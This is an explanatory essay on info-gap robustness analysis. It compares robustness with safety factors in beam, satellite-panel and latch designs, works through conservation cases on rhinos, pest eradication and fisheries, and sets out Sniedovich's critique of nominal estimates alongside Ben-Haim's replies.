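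The uniform layer does have one advantage, which is that it lets the beam carry a weight hung from its tip. This advantage does not affect ĥ, because the info-gap model in this example contains only loads spread along the beam. In the same beam theory, any weight at the tip overstresses the last stretch of a beam that tapers to a point, however much the engineer has scaled it up. The beam with the uniform layer is 9 millimetres thick at the tip and can hold 1,000 newtons there, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram object, while also carrying its estimated load. An engineer who compared the two beams only by their robustness would call them equal and choose the lighter one, which is a bad choice if anyone might hang something from the end.

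### Converting robustness into a factor

The safety factor that corresponds to a given robustness depends on which quantity is uncertain. If the load may exceed its estimate by a fraction h, the strength has to be 1 + h times the estimated load. If the strength may fall short of its estimate by a fraction h, the estimated strength has to be 1/(1 − h) times the load, which is a larger factor.

| Quantity in doubt | Factor needed | For ĥ = 0.3 | For ĥ = 0.5 |
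|---|---|---|---|
| Load only | 1 + ĥ | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Strength only | 1/(1 − ĥ) | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Both, by the same fraction | (1 + ĥ)/(1 − ĥ) | 1.86 | 3.00 |

These formulas assume that stress is proportional to load. They can also be used to find the robustness that a given safety factor provides. A safety factor of 1.5 covers an error of up to 50 per cent in the load, 33 per cent in the strength, or 20 per cent in both at once, so the factor means little unless the engineer states which error it is meant to cover.

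*An info-gap application to robust design of a prestressed space structure* (Hot, Weisser and Cogan, 2017) uses the method to re-examine the customary safety factors for satellite solar panels. The panels are folded during launch. Engineers put small shock absorbers called snubbers between neighbouring panels and press the panels against them with a force called the prestress. If the vibration overcomes the prestress, the panels separate and can knock together, damaging the solar generators and fragile equipment on board. The actual prestress is hard to determine because the stiffness is uncertain and the geometry has small defects.

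Hot and his co-authors built a simplified computer model with two plates for the panels and two springs for the snubbers. They required the force on a snubber to stay below the prestress when the structure shakes at one of its natural frequencies, and they let the true prestress differ from its estimate by an unknown fraction. They chose a level of shaking at which a prestress of 2 newtons is only just enough, so a design with an estimated prestress of 2 newtons has zero robustness. With an estimate of 4 newtons the design tolerates a fractional error of 0.5, and with 6 newtons it tolerates 0.68.

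According to Hot and colleagues, aerospace engineers typically use factors between 1.05 and 1.2. To reach a robustness of 0.3 with an estimated prestress of 2 newtons, they would need a factor of 1.43. With 4 or 6 newtons, any factor above 1 is enough. The 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.3), as in the table, because the prestress acts as a strength. By the same formula, the typical factors cover a prestress 5 to 17 per cent below its estimate.

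The paper's formula multiplies the prestress by the safety factor inside the requirement. This protects the panels only if the engineers install 1.43 times as much prestress, or about 2.9 newtons. If they multiplied the permitted force on paper without changing the snubbers, they would only make the test easier to pass.

The target of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the study contains no measurements of how far real prestress strays from its estimate, so this result does not show that the customary factors are too low. A factor of 1.2 is adequate if technicians can set the prestress to within about 15 per cent. Hot and his colleagues call the uncertainty model the key component of the approach and suggest experiments to define it more accurately.

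They also show that stiffer snubbers can increase robustness without a larger safety factor. They repeated the calculation for four snubber stiffnesses, each ten times the one before. The stiffest gave the most robust design, but the first tenfold increase brought no gain, because snubber stiffness changes how the whole structure vibrates. This would have been hard to predict without running the model.

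### Reading a factor from a simulation

In many designs, no simple formula connects the safety factor with the robustness, so the engineer has to read both from a computed curve. Engineers have done this for a plastic latch, about 4 mm long and 4 mm wide, that holds a compartment door shut on a consumer electronics product. The latch has to bend by an estimated 0.50 mm and spring back for the door to close. The plastic yields at 55 MPa, and a simulation predicts a peak stress of 28 MPa.

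The engineers treated six quantities as uncertain:

- the plastic's stiffness when stretched (its elastic modulus);
- its stiffness in shear;
- its Poisson's ratio, which measures how much it narrows when stretched;
- its density;
- the distance by which the latch bends, called the contact displacement;
- a correction for the brief overshoot in load when the latch snaps into place.

They gave each one a plausible range, partly from manufacturers' data, and scaled the info-gap model so that h = 1 reproduces those ranges. They also had to allow for numerical error in the simulation, which divides the latch into small cells. With 0.2-millimetre cells, the computed stress could be off by as much as 4.76 MPa. Halving the cell size would have cut this to 1.63 MPa, but each run would have taken 54 minutes instead of four, and they needed several hundred runs. They kept the coarser cells and shifted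 the whole robustness curve by 4.76 MPa as a precaution.

With a stress limit of 55 MPa, the latch has a robustness of 0.40. In this study the safety factor is the fraction by which the designer sets the stress limit below the yield stress. A factor of 18 per cent lowers the limit to 45 MPa and the robustness to 0.10. The engineers also tried a variant 20 per cent longer and 20 per cent wider, which uses 44 per cent more plastic and has a robustness of 1.0 at 45 MPa.

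In their model, h multiplies the assumed ranges, which are different fractions of the nominal values. They are therefore mistaken to explain the robustness of 0.40 as a guarantee that the latch is safe as long as no variable deviates from its nominal value by more than 40 per cent.

| Quantity | Nominal value | Range at h = 1 | Range at h = 0.40 | Deviation from nominal at h = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
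| Contact displacement | 0.50 mm | 0.20 to 0.80 mm | 0.38 to 0.62 mm | 24% either way |
| Elastic modulus | 2.0 GPa | 2.0 to 3.0 GPa | 2.0 to 2.4 GPa | 20% up, none down |
| Shear modulus | 0.73 GPa | 0.71 to 1.11 GPa | 0.72 to 0.88 GPa | 21% up, 1% down |

A designer who believed the 40 per cent figure might approve a door that bends the latch by 0.70 millimetres, although the analysis guarantees nothing beyond 0.62. The robustness of 0.10 at the stricter limit covers a displacement error of only 0.03 millimetres, or 6 per cent, while the variant's 1.0 covers 60 per cent. The comparison between the two latches still holds, because the engineers used the same ranges for both. But anyone judging whether 0.40 is enough should first convert it back into millimetres and gigapascals.

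The engineers call the larger latch undoubtedly the better decision, with higher manufacturing cost as its only drawback, but this verdict also needs some caution. A separate conference paper on the same kind of latch also compares a nominal design with a variant that needs 44 per cent more material, but it reports only a 10 per cent improvement in robustness and rejects the variant as not viable. If the two analyses concern the same pair of designs, as seems likely, the value of the extra plastic depends heavily on how the analyst set up the problem.

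### When extra strength adds no robustness

Some info-gap models yield no safety factor. In another of Ben-Haim's examples, a spring fails when the force on it exceeds a critical load. The engineer's best estimate is that every force up to some maximum is equally likely. She knows that larger forces may occur, but not how often or how large. She accepts a failure probability of, say, 1 per cent. The horizon of uncertainty is the probability that the force exceeds the estimated maximum, and the model sets no limit on how large the force may be.

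If the critical load is 99 per cent of the supposed maximum, the estimated failure probability is exactly 1 per cent and the robustness is zero. If the spring is strengthened until its critical load equals the maximum, the robustness rises to 0.01. Making the spring stronger still, even twice as strong, doesn't increase the robustness further, because the model allows all the stray probability to lie above any critical load.

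The stronger spring is safer in practice because it survives forces that break the weaker one. The model can't show this because it allows forces of any size at every horizon h above zero. To derive a safety factor, an engineer needs a model in which larger errors require a larger h, as they do for the cantilever. If she knows nothing about how large the forces might be, she can't use the calculation to decide how strong to make the spring.

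### Counting the same doubt twice

Many engineers already use a customary safety factor when they begin a robustness analysis. If they keep it and also require robustness, they may allow for the same error twice.

Suppose a design rule allows for uncertain loads with a safety factor of 1.5, keeping the cantilever's stress below 100 MPa when its steel yields at 150 MPa. To cover the same uncertainty, the engineer also requires the beam to tolerate a 50 per cent overload. The beam now has to stay below 100 MPa at 1.5 times the estimated load, so it won't yield until the load reaches 2.25 times the estimate. This allows for an overload of 125 per cent instead of the 50 per cent she intended. With the scaled taper, the beam is 50 per cent heavier than the lightest one, when 22 per cent would have been enough. With the uniform layer, it is twice as heavy as the lightest one.

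Multiplying the two figures is correct if they cover different uncertainties. If the design rule allows for variation between batches of steel and hidden flaws in welds, the combined factor of 2.25 lets the beam survive a load 50 per cent above its estimate and a strength one-third below its estimate at the same time. The arithmetic is the same whether the figures cover different uncertainties or the same one, so the engineer can only tell which is true by finding out what the rule was for.

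The latch's customary safety factor and its robustness both have to fit within the margin between the predicted stress of 28 MPa and the yield stress of 55 MPa. When the engineers raised the safety factor from zero to 18 per cent, the robustness fell from 0.40 to 0.10, though the latch was no weaker. They describe this as a trade-off between caution in the requirement and robustness to errors in the model. That makes sense if the 18 per cent covers things the simulation leaves out, such as variation in the yield stress, which isn't one of the six uncertain quantities, or the device being dropped on a hard floor. But if the 18 per cent is meant to cover uncertainty about how far the latch will bend, h already covers that, and a designer who switches to the larger latch because 0.10 looks too low may be using more plastic than she needs.

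The same question applies to the solar panels. Hot and colleagues note that aerospace engineers commonly add a factor at each design step. Two factors of 1.2 multiply to 1.44, slightly more than the 1.43 needed for a robustness of 0.3. Customary practice therefore already meets the target for the weakest case in the study, but only if both factors go toward extra prestress rather than one covering something else, such as stronger shaking than expected.

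The nominal estimate can also contain hidden padding. Suppose a colleague's best estimate of the cantilever's load was 1,600 newtons per metre, but they added a quarter to be safe and reported 2,000. A beam designed to tolerate 50 per cent more than the reported load yields at 3,000 newtons per metre, which is 88 per cent above the best estimate.

An engineer can avoid most of this by measuring the error from an unpadded estimate and setting the limit at the level where the part fails. The computed robustness then includes all the design's protection against the errors in the info-gap model, and she can add a separate factor for each doubt the model leaves out. A robustness analysis alone doesn't justify dropping the customary factor, because the analysis may rest on assumptions that are wrong. The cantilever with F = 0.5 tolerates a 50 per cent overload if the steel is as strong as she thinks,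 but it yields at a 35 per cent overload if the steel is 10 per cent weaker.

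## Conservation decisions: which action to fund and when to stop searching

Conservation managers can't try three rescue plans on the same rhino population and keep the one that works, whereas an engineer can load a spare beam until it bends. They also often have no failure point comparable to the beam's yield stress, so they have to choose much of the performance requirement themselves. Ecologists have used info-gap analysis to find out how errors in their estimates would change the ranking of possible actions, but they have seldom tracked the chosen action to see whether it succeeded.

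### Three plans for the Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s, the Sumatran rhino survived only in a few small groups in South-East Asia, and logging and dam-building threatened its unprotected habitat. In 1987, Maguire and two colleagues compared rescue plans by expected utility, and captive breeding ranked highest. When managers tried it, rhino numbers did not rise, and capturing wild rhinos seriously harmed at least some populations.

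In *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a simplified version of the decision that kept three options: captive breeding, a new reserve, and translocation (moving animals to another site). They considered four possible causes of decline and assumed that only one was at work. One cause, "demographic accidents", covers chance events such as a run of male births, which can wipe out a very small population. The utility of each option is the probability that the population lasts another 30 years.

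| Cause of decline | Probability of cause | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.095** | **0.14** | **0.195** |

Because the utilities are probabilities, the expected utility is the population's overall chance of survival. Captive breeding gives the highest chance, 19.5 per cent, so a manager who maximises expected utility chooses it.

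Regan and her co-authors then let every number in the table differ from its estimate by up to a fraction h, using the same h for the utilities and the probabilities. The four probabilities still have to add up to 1. In the worst case, every chance of survival falls by the full fraction, and probability moves from the other causes to demographic accidents, where all three plans do worst. Demographic accidents start with half the total probability, so their share can rise by a fraction h while each of the others falls by the same fraction. The worst-case chances of survival are then:

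- captive breeding: (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h)
- new reserve: (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h)
- translocation: (1 − h)(0.095 − 0.045h)

Captive breeding starts highest and falls fastest, because it helps a great deal against poaching and hardly at all against demographic accidents.

Regan and colleagues use a graph to rank three options under three requirements. If the manager insists on a chance of at least 0.28, no option is acceptable, even at the nominal estimates. At 0.12 they recommend captive breeding but warn that its robustness is rather low. At 0.07 they recommend the new reserve, which has a robustness of about 0.34. On their graph, the reserve overtakes captive breeding at an error of about 0.15, and captive breeding is the worst of the three options beyond 0.4.

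The paper's printed equations do not give these crossing points when applied to its table. At h = 0.15, captive breeding still guarantees a chance of 0.142 and the reserve only 0.113. The reserve overtakes captive breeding at about h = 0.41, and captive breeding doesn't fall behind translocation until h = 0.71. Either the graph depends on a step the paper omits or it contains an error.

| Required chance of survival | ĥ, translocation | ĥ, new reserve | ĥ, captive breeding |
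|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The recomputed figures support the recommendation at 0.12, where captive breeding tolerates twice as much error as the reserve. At 0.07 the two options are nearly tied, and even at 0.05 the reserve is only slightly ahead, so the case for preferring the reserve is much weaker than the paper suggests.

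Errors in the utilities can't change the ranking on their own, because they multiply every option by the same factor, 1 − h. The ranking changes only because the worst case makes demographic accidents more likely. If the other three causes keep their relative proportions, the reserve becomes the better choice once the probability of demographic accidents passes about 70 per cent, compared with the estimated 50. A manager could ask a rhino biologist whether 70 per cent is plausible, which is probably more useful than asking whether a robustness of 0.41 is high.

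The requirement is harder to defend here than it was for the beam, because nothing special happens to a rhino population when its chance of survival drops below 7 per cent. Like the council clearing its building plot, a manager may also care about the predicted outcome, which here favours captive breeding.

Regan and her co-authors list five possible explanations for the later failure of captive breeding, so the failure is not clear evidence for the info-gap ranking. The original analysis may have left out a cause of decline, treated overlapping causes as separate, or ignored changes over time. Its probabilities and utilities may have been wrong, or they may have been right and the rhinos unlucky. The info-gap analysis addresses only the possibility that the numbers were wrong, though Regan and her co-authors think all four threats probably affected the rhinos at once. They also assigned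 the utilities subjectively, for illustration, and left out the costs that Maguire's team had estimated separately, which anyone deciding what to fund would need. The study reports no outcome for a new reserve, so it can't show that the reserve would have done better.

### When to declare an invasive species gone

When managers trying to eradicate a pest stop finding it, they have to decide how long to keep looking. Survivors may spread again if they stop too soon, but continuing too long wastes money on searching for a pest that is already gone. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023) report in *Invasive species eradication* that many programmes rely on rules of thumb. A popular rule for animal pests is two years without a detection, while managers of weeds often wait three to five years. In 2006, Regan and others proposed choosing the number of surveys that minimises the total expected cost.

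That calculation needs the probability that the species is still present after a series of surveys has failed to find it. Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), in *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, asked how an error in this probability would affect the decision. The critic Moshe Sniedovich sets out their cost model in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010). After d consecutive surveys without a detection, the expected cost of declaring eradication is

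(d − 1)Cₛ + uCₑ,

where Cₛ is the cost of a survey, Cₑ is the cost of the escape and damage that follow a false declaration, and u is the probability that the species is still there. The nominal estimate of u is 0.136 raised to the power d, so each further survey without a detection cuts the estimated probability to about a seventh. The requirement is that the expected cost stays within a budget N.

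If the true probability may exceed its estimate by a fraction h, the robustness is

ĥ(d) = [N − (d − 1)Cₛ] / (0.136ᵈCₑ) − 1.

This is the money left after paying for the surveys, divided by the estimated damage, minus 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a survey costs $1,000, a false declaration costs $1 million, and the budget is $10,000. Four surveys minimise expected cost, at about $3,300. Ten surveys maximise robustness, because each extra survey costs a fixed $1,000 but divides the estimated damage by seven. In this model, the most robust plan always spends nearly the whole budget on surveys. The cost of a false declaration doesn't affect the most robust number of surveys, since it divides every plan's robustness by the same amount. Rout and colleagues report this result and conclude that managers should conduct at least as many surveys as the number that minimises expected cost.

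Sniedovich objects that the paper's proof is faulty and that the conclusion fails under another uncertainty model in the appendix. For fractional errors, though, a short argument supports the conclusion if the cheapest plan is within budget. Dropping surveys from that plan saves some money but must add at least as much to the expected damage, or the shorter plan would have been cheaper. Because the cheapest plan is within budget, the money left after paying for its surveys is at least as large as the expected damage. Increasing both by the same amount, or the damage by more, can't raise the ratio of money to damage, so the shorter plan can't be more robust.

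Sniedovich's objection to measuring the error as a fraction is more serious. After ten surveys, the estimated probability that the species is still there is about two in a billion, and the plan tolerates an error of more than 460,000 times that estimate. Even so, it stays within budget only if the true probability is below 0.1 per cent, because ten surveys leave only $1,000 for expected damage. Four surveys leave $7,000, which raises the limit to 0.7 per cent. Sniedovich points out that if the analyst measures the error as the difference between two probabilities, the most robust number of surveys is the one that minimises expected cost, which here is four.

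Which measure is better depends on why the estimate might be wrong. If each survey is less effective than expected, and cuts the probability to 40 per cent of its previous value instead of 13.6 per cent, the expected cost is about $9,100 with ten surveys and about $28,600 with four, so more searching is the right precaution. But if some animals avoid every survey, and the probability of their presence stays at 0.5 per cent however long the search goes on, the expected cost is $14,000 with ten surveys and $8,000 with four.

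### Surveys that all miss the same animal

The effect of a blind spot shared by the surveys is easier to see if we ignore costs. Suppose managers want at most a 1 per cent chance of missing a species that is present. Their best estimate is that each survey has a 0.5 probability of detecting it, and they assume the surveys are independent, so missing the species once doesn't make missing it again more likely.

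If the true detection probability is a fraction h below the estimate, each survey misses the species with probability (1 + h)/2. With n surveys, the requirement is

((1 + h)/2)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so ĥ = 2 × 0.01^(1/n) − 1.

| Surveys | Chance of missing the species, if the estimate is right | ĥ if surveys are independent | ĥ with a 0.5% blind spot | ĥ with a 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
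| 7 | 0.8% | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 |

Seven surveys just meet the requirement if the detection probability is 0.5, but fail it at 0.48. Ten surveys are enough down to about 0.37, and twenty down to about 0.21. As with the cantilever, managers can also choose the robustness first and then solve for the number of surveys. They need 17 surveys to tolerate a fall of one-half in the detection probability, and 90 for a fall of nine-tenths.

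All of this assumes that the surveys are independent. Ramsey and colleagues mention "device-shy" animals, which avoid traps or other detection devices. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the only survivors are device-shy, and every survey uses the same devices, the chance of missing survivors can never fall below 2 per cent, so no number of surveys meets the requirement. If that chance is 0.5 per cent, the requirement can still be met, but half of the permitted risk is already used up, so seven surveys are no longer enough.

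The robustness of 0.59 for twenty surveys doesn't account for this problem, because h covers only errors in the detection probability. An analyst who suspects a blind spot can include it as a second uncertain quantity. If she lets its probability grow from zero to 2 per cent as h grows from 0 to 1, the robustness of twenty surveys falls to 0.44, and no number of surveys can raise it above 0.5. Past that point, managers would do better to change the search method than to repeat it. Ramsey and his co-authors recommend combining methods, including some that don't require the animal to approach a device, such as cameras or environmental DNA tests. *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) lists unpredictable detectability among the reasons eradication campaigns often fail.

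The 1 per cent requirement concerns how often surveys would miss a species that is present, not the chance that the species is still there. That chance also depends on how well the earlier trapping or poisoning worked. If managers thought before the surveys that the species was 90 per cent likely to have survived, seven surveys without a detection would reduce that to about 7 per cent, even if the detection probability were exactly 0.5. If they had thought survival only 50 per cent likely, the same surveys would reduce it to about 0.8 per cent.

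### A fishery with 81 uncertain quantities

The rhino and survey calculations are short enough for a manager to see which error affects the answer most. Gasche, Mahévas and Marchal (2013), in *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models*, tried a version of info-gap analysis on a computer simulation with 81 uncertain parameters. The simulation follows sole and plaice in the English Channel, and the boats that catch them, month by month from 2008 to 2017. Each year, a rule sets a catch limit for each species, gradually moving fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills the fish, towards a target meant to give the largest sustainable catch. For each species in the eastern Channel, the requirement was that spawning biomass, the total weight of fish mature enough to breed, exceed 8,000 tonnes.

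A strict info-gap analysis would start at the reference values and widen the sets until the spawning biomass first fell below the limit. Gasche and his co-authors instead explored a fixed window, 50 per cent either side of nearly every reference value. They did so because in fisheries the reference values themselves often miss the goal or barely meet it, so the robustness would be tiny even where many other plausible values lead to success.

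They ran the simulation for combinations of values spread across this window and identified the most influential parameters. They then used classification trees, which split the runs repeatedly, each time by whether one parameter lies above or below some value, until the groups are mostly successes or mostly failures. They called a group robust if at least 99 per cent of its runs met the goal.

No management rule was robust across the whole window for either species. For sole, some rules were robust as long as average fish weight and recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock each year) did not fall too far.

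| Rule for sole | Largest fall in average weight | Largest fall in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule, first combination | 32% | 12% |
| Current rule, second combination | 24% | 22% |
| Target fishing mortality cut by at least 26% | 18% | 37% |

The stricter rule also needs a limit on natural deaths. One table in the paper gives this limit as a 10 per cent rise, but the figures in another imply 30 per cent.

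Gasche and colleagues consider a fall of more than 22 per cent in recruitment likely enough to justify less fishing, and in their discussion they suggest cutting the target by more than half. But a 26 per cent cut was already enough to tolerate a 37 per cent fall, and they did not simulate any cut of more than half. The danger may also be smaller than they imply, because their model uses the same recruitment every year from 2011 onwards. A 22 per cent fall in the model therefore means poor recruitment every year, which is much worse for the stock than a single bad year.

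The drop in the tolerance for lighter fish, from 24 to 18 per cent, is odd, because less fishing should leave the stock better able to withstand any misfortune. The most likely explanation is that a classification tree describes the boundary between success and failure with straight cuts, one parameter at a time, and different cuts can give different combinations of tolerances for much the same boundary. The authors acknowledge that some of their results may be too conservative and that the boundary's position is still uncertain.

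Plaice had a smaller safety margin than sole. Under the current rule, its average weight could fall by no more than 13 per cent, two other biological conditions also had to hold, and the target fishing mortality could not rise above its existing value. This fits the history of the two stocks, since plaice had been fished more heavily than sole over the previous two decades.

The choice of a 50 per cent window affected which parameters looked important. Average weight had the most influence on most outcomes and alone explained up to 60 per cent of the variation in the catch. But the weight of fish at a given age doesn't vary much, and the authors acknowledge that testing such a wide range may have exaggerated its importance. Scaling each window to what is known about that parameter might change the ranking.

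The tolerances in the table are also weaker guarantees than an ordinary ĥ. A "robust" group may contain up to 1 per cent failures, and a sample of runs is unlikely to include the worst combination of 81 parameters. However, the parameters that the tree did not restrict vary across their full windows in each group, so the tolerance for poor recruitment doesn't depend on everything else being right. But all the runs use the same equations. Gasche and his co-authors assumed that errors in the model's structure matter less than errors in its parameters, an assumption that critics had already called a main flaw of earlier info-gap studies.

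The paper appeared in 2013 and its simulations run to 2017, so its forecasts could not yet be compared with what happened to the fish. It suggests that even if the forecasts are inexact, managers can use the results to decide which uncertainty to reduce first. They can do this by comparing the cost of measuring an influential quantity more accurately, for instance by taking more samples, with the cost of missing the goal.

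## Choosing the nominal estimate, and the charge that the choice is arbitrary

An info-gap analysis measures every error from the nominal estimate, so a bad estimate could spoil the whole calculation. Gasche and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their English Channel study by exploring a wide fixed window around their reference values. More commonly, analysts search outwards from the estimate until they reach the first failure. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, thinks this practice makes the method useless for the problems it was designed for. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, a web page that is part of his campaign against the method, he calls it a "voodoo decision theory" because it turns a guess into a recommendation that looks reliable.

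### Robustness as a radius of stability

Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, identifies robustness with a much older quantity, the radius of stability. Imagine a map on which every point is a possible value of the uncertain quantities, and shade the points at which a system works. The radius of stability at a chosen point is the radius of the largest circle around it that contains only shaded points. If the chosen point is the nominal estimate and the circles are the info-gap sets, this radius is ĥ. (He also argues that the formula is a special case of maximin, which is a separate dispute.)

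*Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) traces the term to 1957, when von Hoerner used it for the distance beyond which external forces sweep stars away. Control engineers later used it to measure how large a disturbance a system can take before it becomes unstable. Sniedovich does not object to these uses, because they concern small departures from a known value.

He explains the difference with a greenhouse. A strawberry grower knows what temperature the crop needs and wants a climate control unit that copes with large deviations from it, so it makes sense to measure the unit's tolerance from that temperature. Another grower has to buy a unit before deciding what to grow. He could guess a temperature and choose the unit with the widest tolerance around his guess, but if he ends up with a crop that needs a very different temperature, he can't tell from that tolerance whether the unit can provide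 it.

Sniedovich argues that info-gap users are in the second grower's position. ĥ describes how an option performs close to the estimate, but under severe uncertainty the estimate may be badly wrong. An info-gap model contains no likelihoods, so it gives no reason to expect the true value to be near the estimate rather than far from it. The most robust option may therefore fail at the true value while a less robust one succeeds. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) lists three conditions that together make the measure unsuitable: a poor estimate, a vast range of possible values and no information about likelihoods.

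The force of this charge depends largely on how poor the estimate is. Sniedovich usually calls it a wild guess and cites Ben-Haim for the phrase. But in Ben-Haim's (2010) list of questions and answers, "wild guess" appears in a question he is answering. He doesn't reject the phrase, and he says the method is useful precisely where the best models and data are highly uncertain. However, an uncertain estimate can still be far better than a wild guess, as a surveyor's count of truckloads is.

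### A small change in the estimate can reverse a ranking

Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100. Option A gives an acceptable result if the quantity is between 7 and 13, and option B if it is between 8 and 100. The analyst estimates 10 and measures error as distance from the estimate. A remains acceptable for errors of up to 3 in either direction, so its robustness is 3. B fails below 8, so its robustness is 2, and the analyst chooses A. If she had estimated 50, A would fail at the estimate, and B would have a robustness of 42.

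| Nominal estimate | ĥ, option A | ĥ, option B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 | 42 |

Moving the estimate from 10 to 11 is enough to reverse the ranking, so even a modest error in the estimate can change which option ranks first. Option A is better only if the true value lies between 7 and 8, where A works and B fails. From 8 to 13 both options work, above 13 only B works, and below 7 neither does.

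With an estimate of 10, A still has a robustness of 3 and B a robustness of 2, even if the analyst learns that the quantity could be as high as 1,000. She finds ĥ by enlarging the set until the option first fails. Because the sets are nested, every larger set contains that same failure, so the option's performance further out cannot change ĥ. Sniedovich calls this outer region "No Man's Land" and finds it absurd that a measure of robustness to severe uncertainty does not depend on how large the uncertainty is.

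"Absurd" seems too strong. A beam that yields at 150 kilonewtons tolerates a 50 per cent overload on an estimate of 100, whether the largest conceivable load is 200 or 2,000. The size of the possible error matters when deciding whether 50 per cent is enough. But the objection does hold against choosing between A and B by ĥ alone. If B also works up to 1,000, its wider range is a good reason to prefer it, and ĥ doesn't reflect that range.

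A large lead in robustness gives an option some protection against changes in the estimate. When the analyst measures error as distance, moving the estimate by some amount changes each option's robustness by at most that amount, so a lead of 1 survives any shift smaller than 0.5. This limit also weakens one of Sniedovich's illustrations, constructed by his student Daphne Do, in which two options have equal robustness until a slight move of the estimate leaves one of them with none. The estimate must have moved by more than that option's original robustness, so the move was slight only in comparison with the full range of possible values.

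### When the estimate affects only the size of the margin

The example works because A and B fail first in different directions. In many safety problems, harm always increases as the uncertain quantity grows. Each option then works up to some threshold, and the option with the higher threshold is more robust whatever the estimate. With a budget of $22,000, the council clearing its building plot could afford 16 truckloads under option 1 and 18 under option 2. Raising the surveyor's estimate from 10 loads to 12 would have lowered the robustnesses from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.33 and 0.5, but option 2 would still have been more robust.

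The estimate still determines how large the margin appears. It also determines the design when an engineer works backwards from a required robustness. If she requires a cantilever to tolerate a load 50 per cent above the estimate, she designs it for 3,000 newtons per metre if the estimate is 2,000, but for only 2,400 if the estimate is 1,600.

Sniedovich complains that the info-gap literature constantly refers to a "best estimate" without explaining how to find it or in what sense it is best. For example, suppose five earlier, similar machines put loads of 60, 60, 100, 130 and 250 kN on their floors. The engineer could take the most common value (60 kN), the middle value (100 kN) or the average (120 kN) as her best estimate for the next machine.

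| Meaning of "best" | Nominal estimate | ĥ for a beam that yields at 150 kN |
|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 60 kN | 1.5 |
| Middle value (median) | 100 kN | 0.5 |
| Average | 120 kN | 0.25 |

The same five observations and the same beam give robustnesses that differ by a factor of six. An engineer who reports only ĥ also omits the most useful fact in the data, that one machine in five would have bent the beam.

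### The widths can reverse a ranking too

Two analysts who agree on the estimate may still rank the options differently if they scale the errors differently. In the example with options A and B, suppose an analyst keeps the estimate of 10 but thinks the quantity could exceed it by twice as much as it could fall short. Her sets run from 10 − h to 10 + 2h. Option A now reaches its upper limit of 13 at h = 1.5, and B reaches its lower limit of 8 at h = 2, so B is now more robust than A.

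When several quantities are uncertain, the analyst also has to set their widths relative to each other, as the council did for the soil and the contractor's fee. An example that Sniedovich made for another argument shows why this matters. A farmer has ten hectares and needs at least 30 tonnes of produce. He estimates a yield of 6 tonnes per hectare for one crop and 5 for another. Planting only the first crop should produce 60 tonnes, and planting six hectares of the first and four of the second should produce 56. Suppose the errors in the two yields lie within a circle of radius h, so that a large error in one leaves less room for error in the other. The single crop then has a robustness of 30/10 = 3. The mixture has a robustness of 26/√(6² + 4²), or about 3.6, so the farmer should plant both crops.

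If the farmer thinks the second yield is twice as uncertain as the first, the circle becomes an ellipse. The mixture's robustness falls to 26/√(6² + 8²) = 2.6, while the robustness of the first crop alone stays at 3. He should now plant only the first crop, even though the estimates, the requirement and the land are unchanged.

The axioms of info-gap theory don't determine which widths are right. Harp and Vesselinov note that the uncertainty model depends on the scenario and has to satisfy few axioms. Some analysts make each width proportional to the estimate. *Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions*, a study of drone planning, lets the true probability of each change in the drone's situation differ from its estimate by up to a fraction of that estimate. At a horizon of 0.5, an event estimated at 40 per cent could have a true probability of anything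 from 20 to 60 per cent, but an event estimated at 1 per cent could reach only 1.5 per cent. If the 1 per cent event is a failure that nobody has had much chance to observe, this model probably allows too little error in the estimate that the analyst has least evidence for.

Other analysts choose the widths by judgement. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* applies info-gap analysis to medical tests when doctors don't know how common the disease is. Its error weight is a "contextual judgment" of the likely size of the error, not an upper limit. In the paper's example, an expert puts the prevalence at 0.15 and thinks this may be wrong by about 30 per cent or more. That suggests a weight of about 0.045, but the paper prints 0.005, which looks like a slip. With the smaller weight, the same error in prevalence corresponds to a value of h nine times as large,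 so a reader who saw only ĥ could badly misjudge how much error the diagnosis tolerates.

### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim's most basic reply is that people have to act on the best knowledge they have. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), published in the same journal issue as *Fooled by Local Robustness*, he warns against "epistemic paralysis" and quotes John Locke on a man who refuses to use his legs because he has no wings. An analyst should learn what she can within her resources, accept that her model will contain errors, and choose an option that can tolerate them.

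This is a good reason to use an estimate, but not to ignore everything else the analyst knows. In the example, she also knows that the quantity may be anywhere up to 100 and that B works over most of that range. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes a 2011 paper by Sprenger, who sees a practical advantage in letting a scientist put her best model straight into the analysis, without a complicated procedure for averaging several models. But he also asks what justifies relying on a single model, which may be highly biased.

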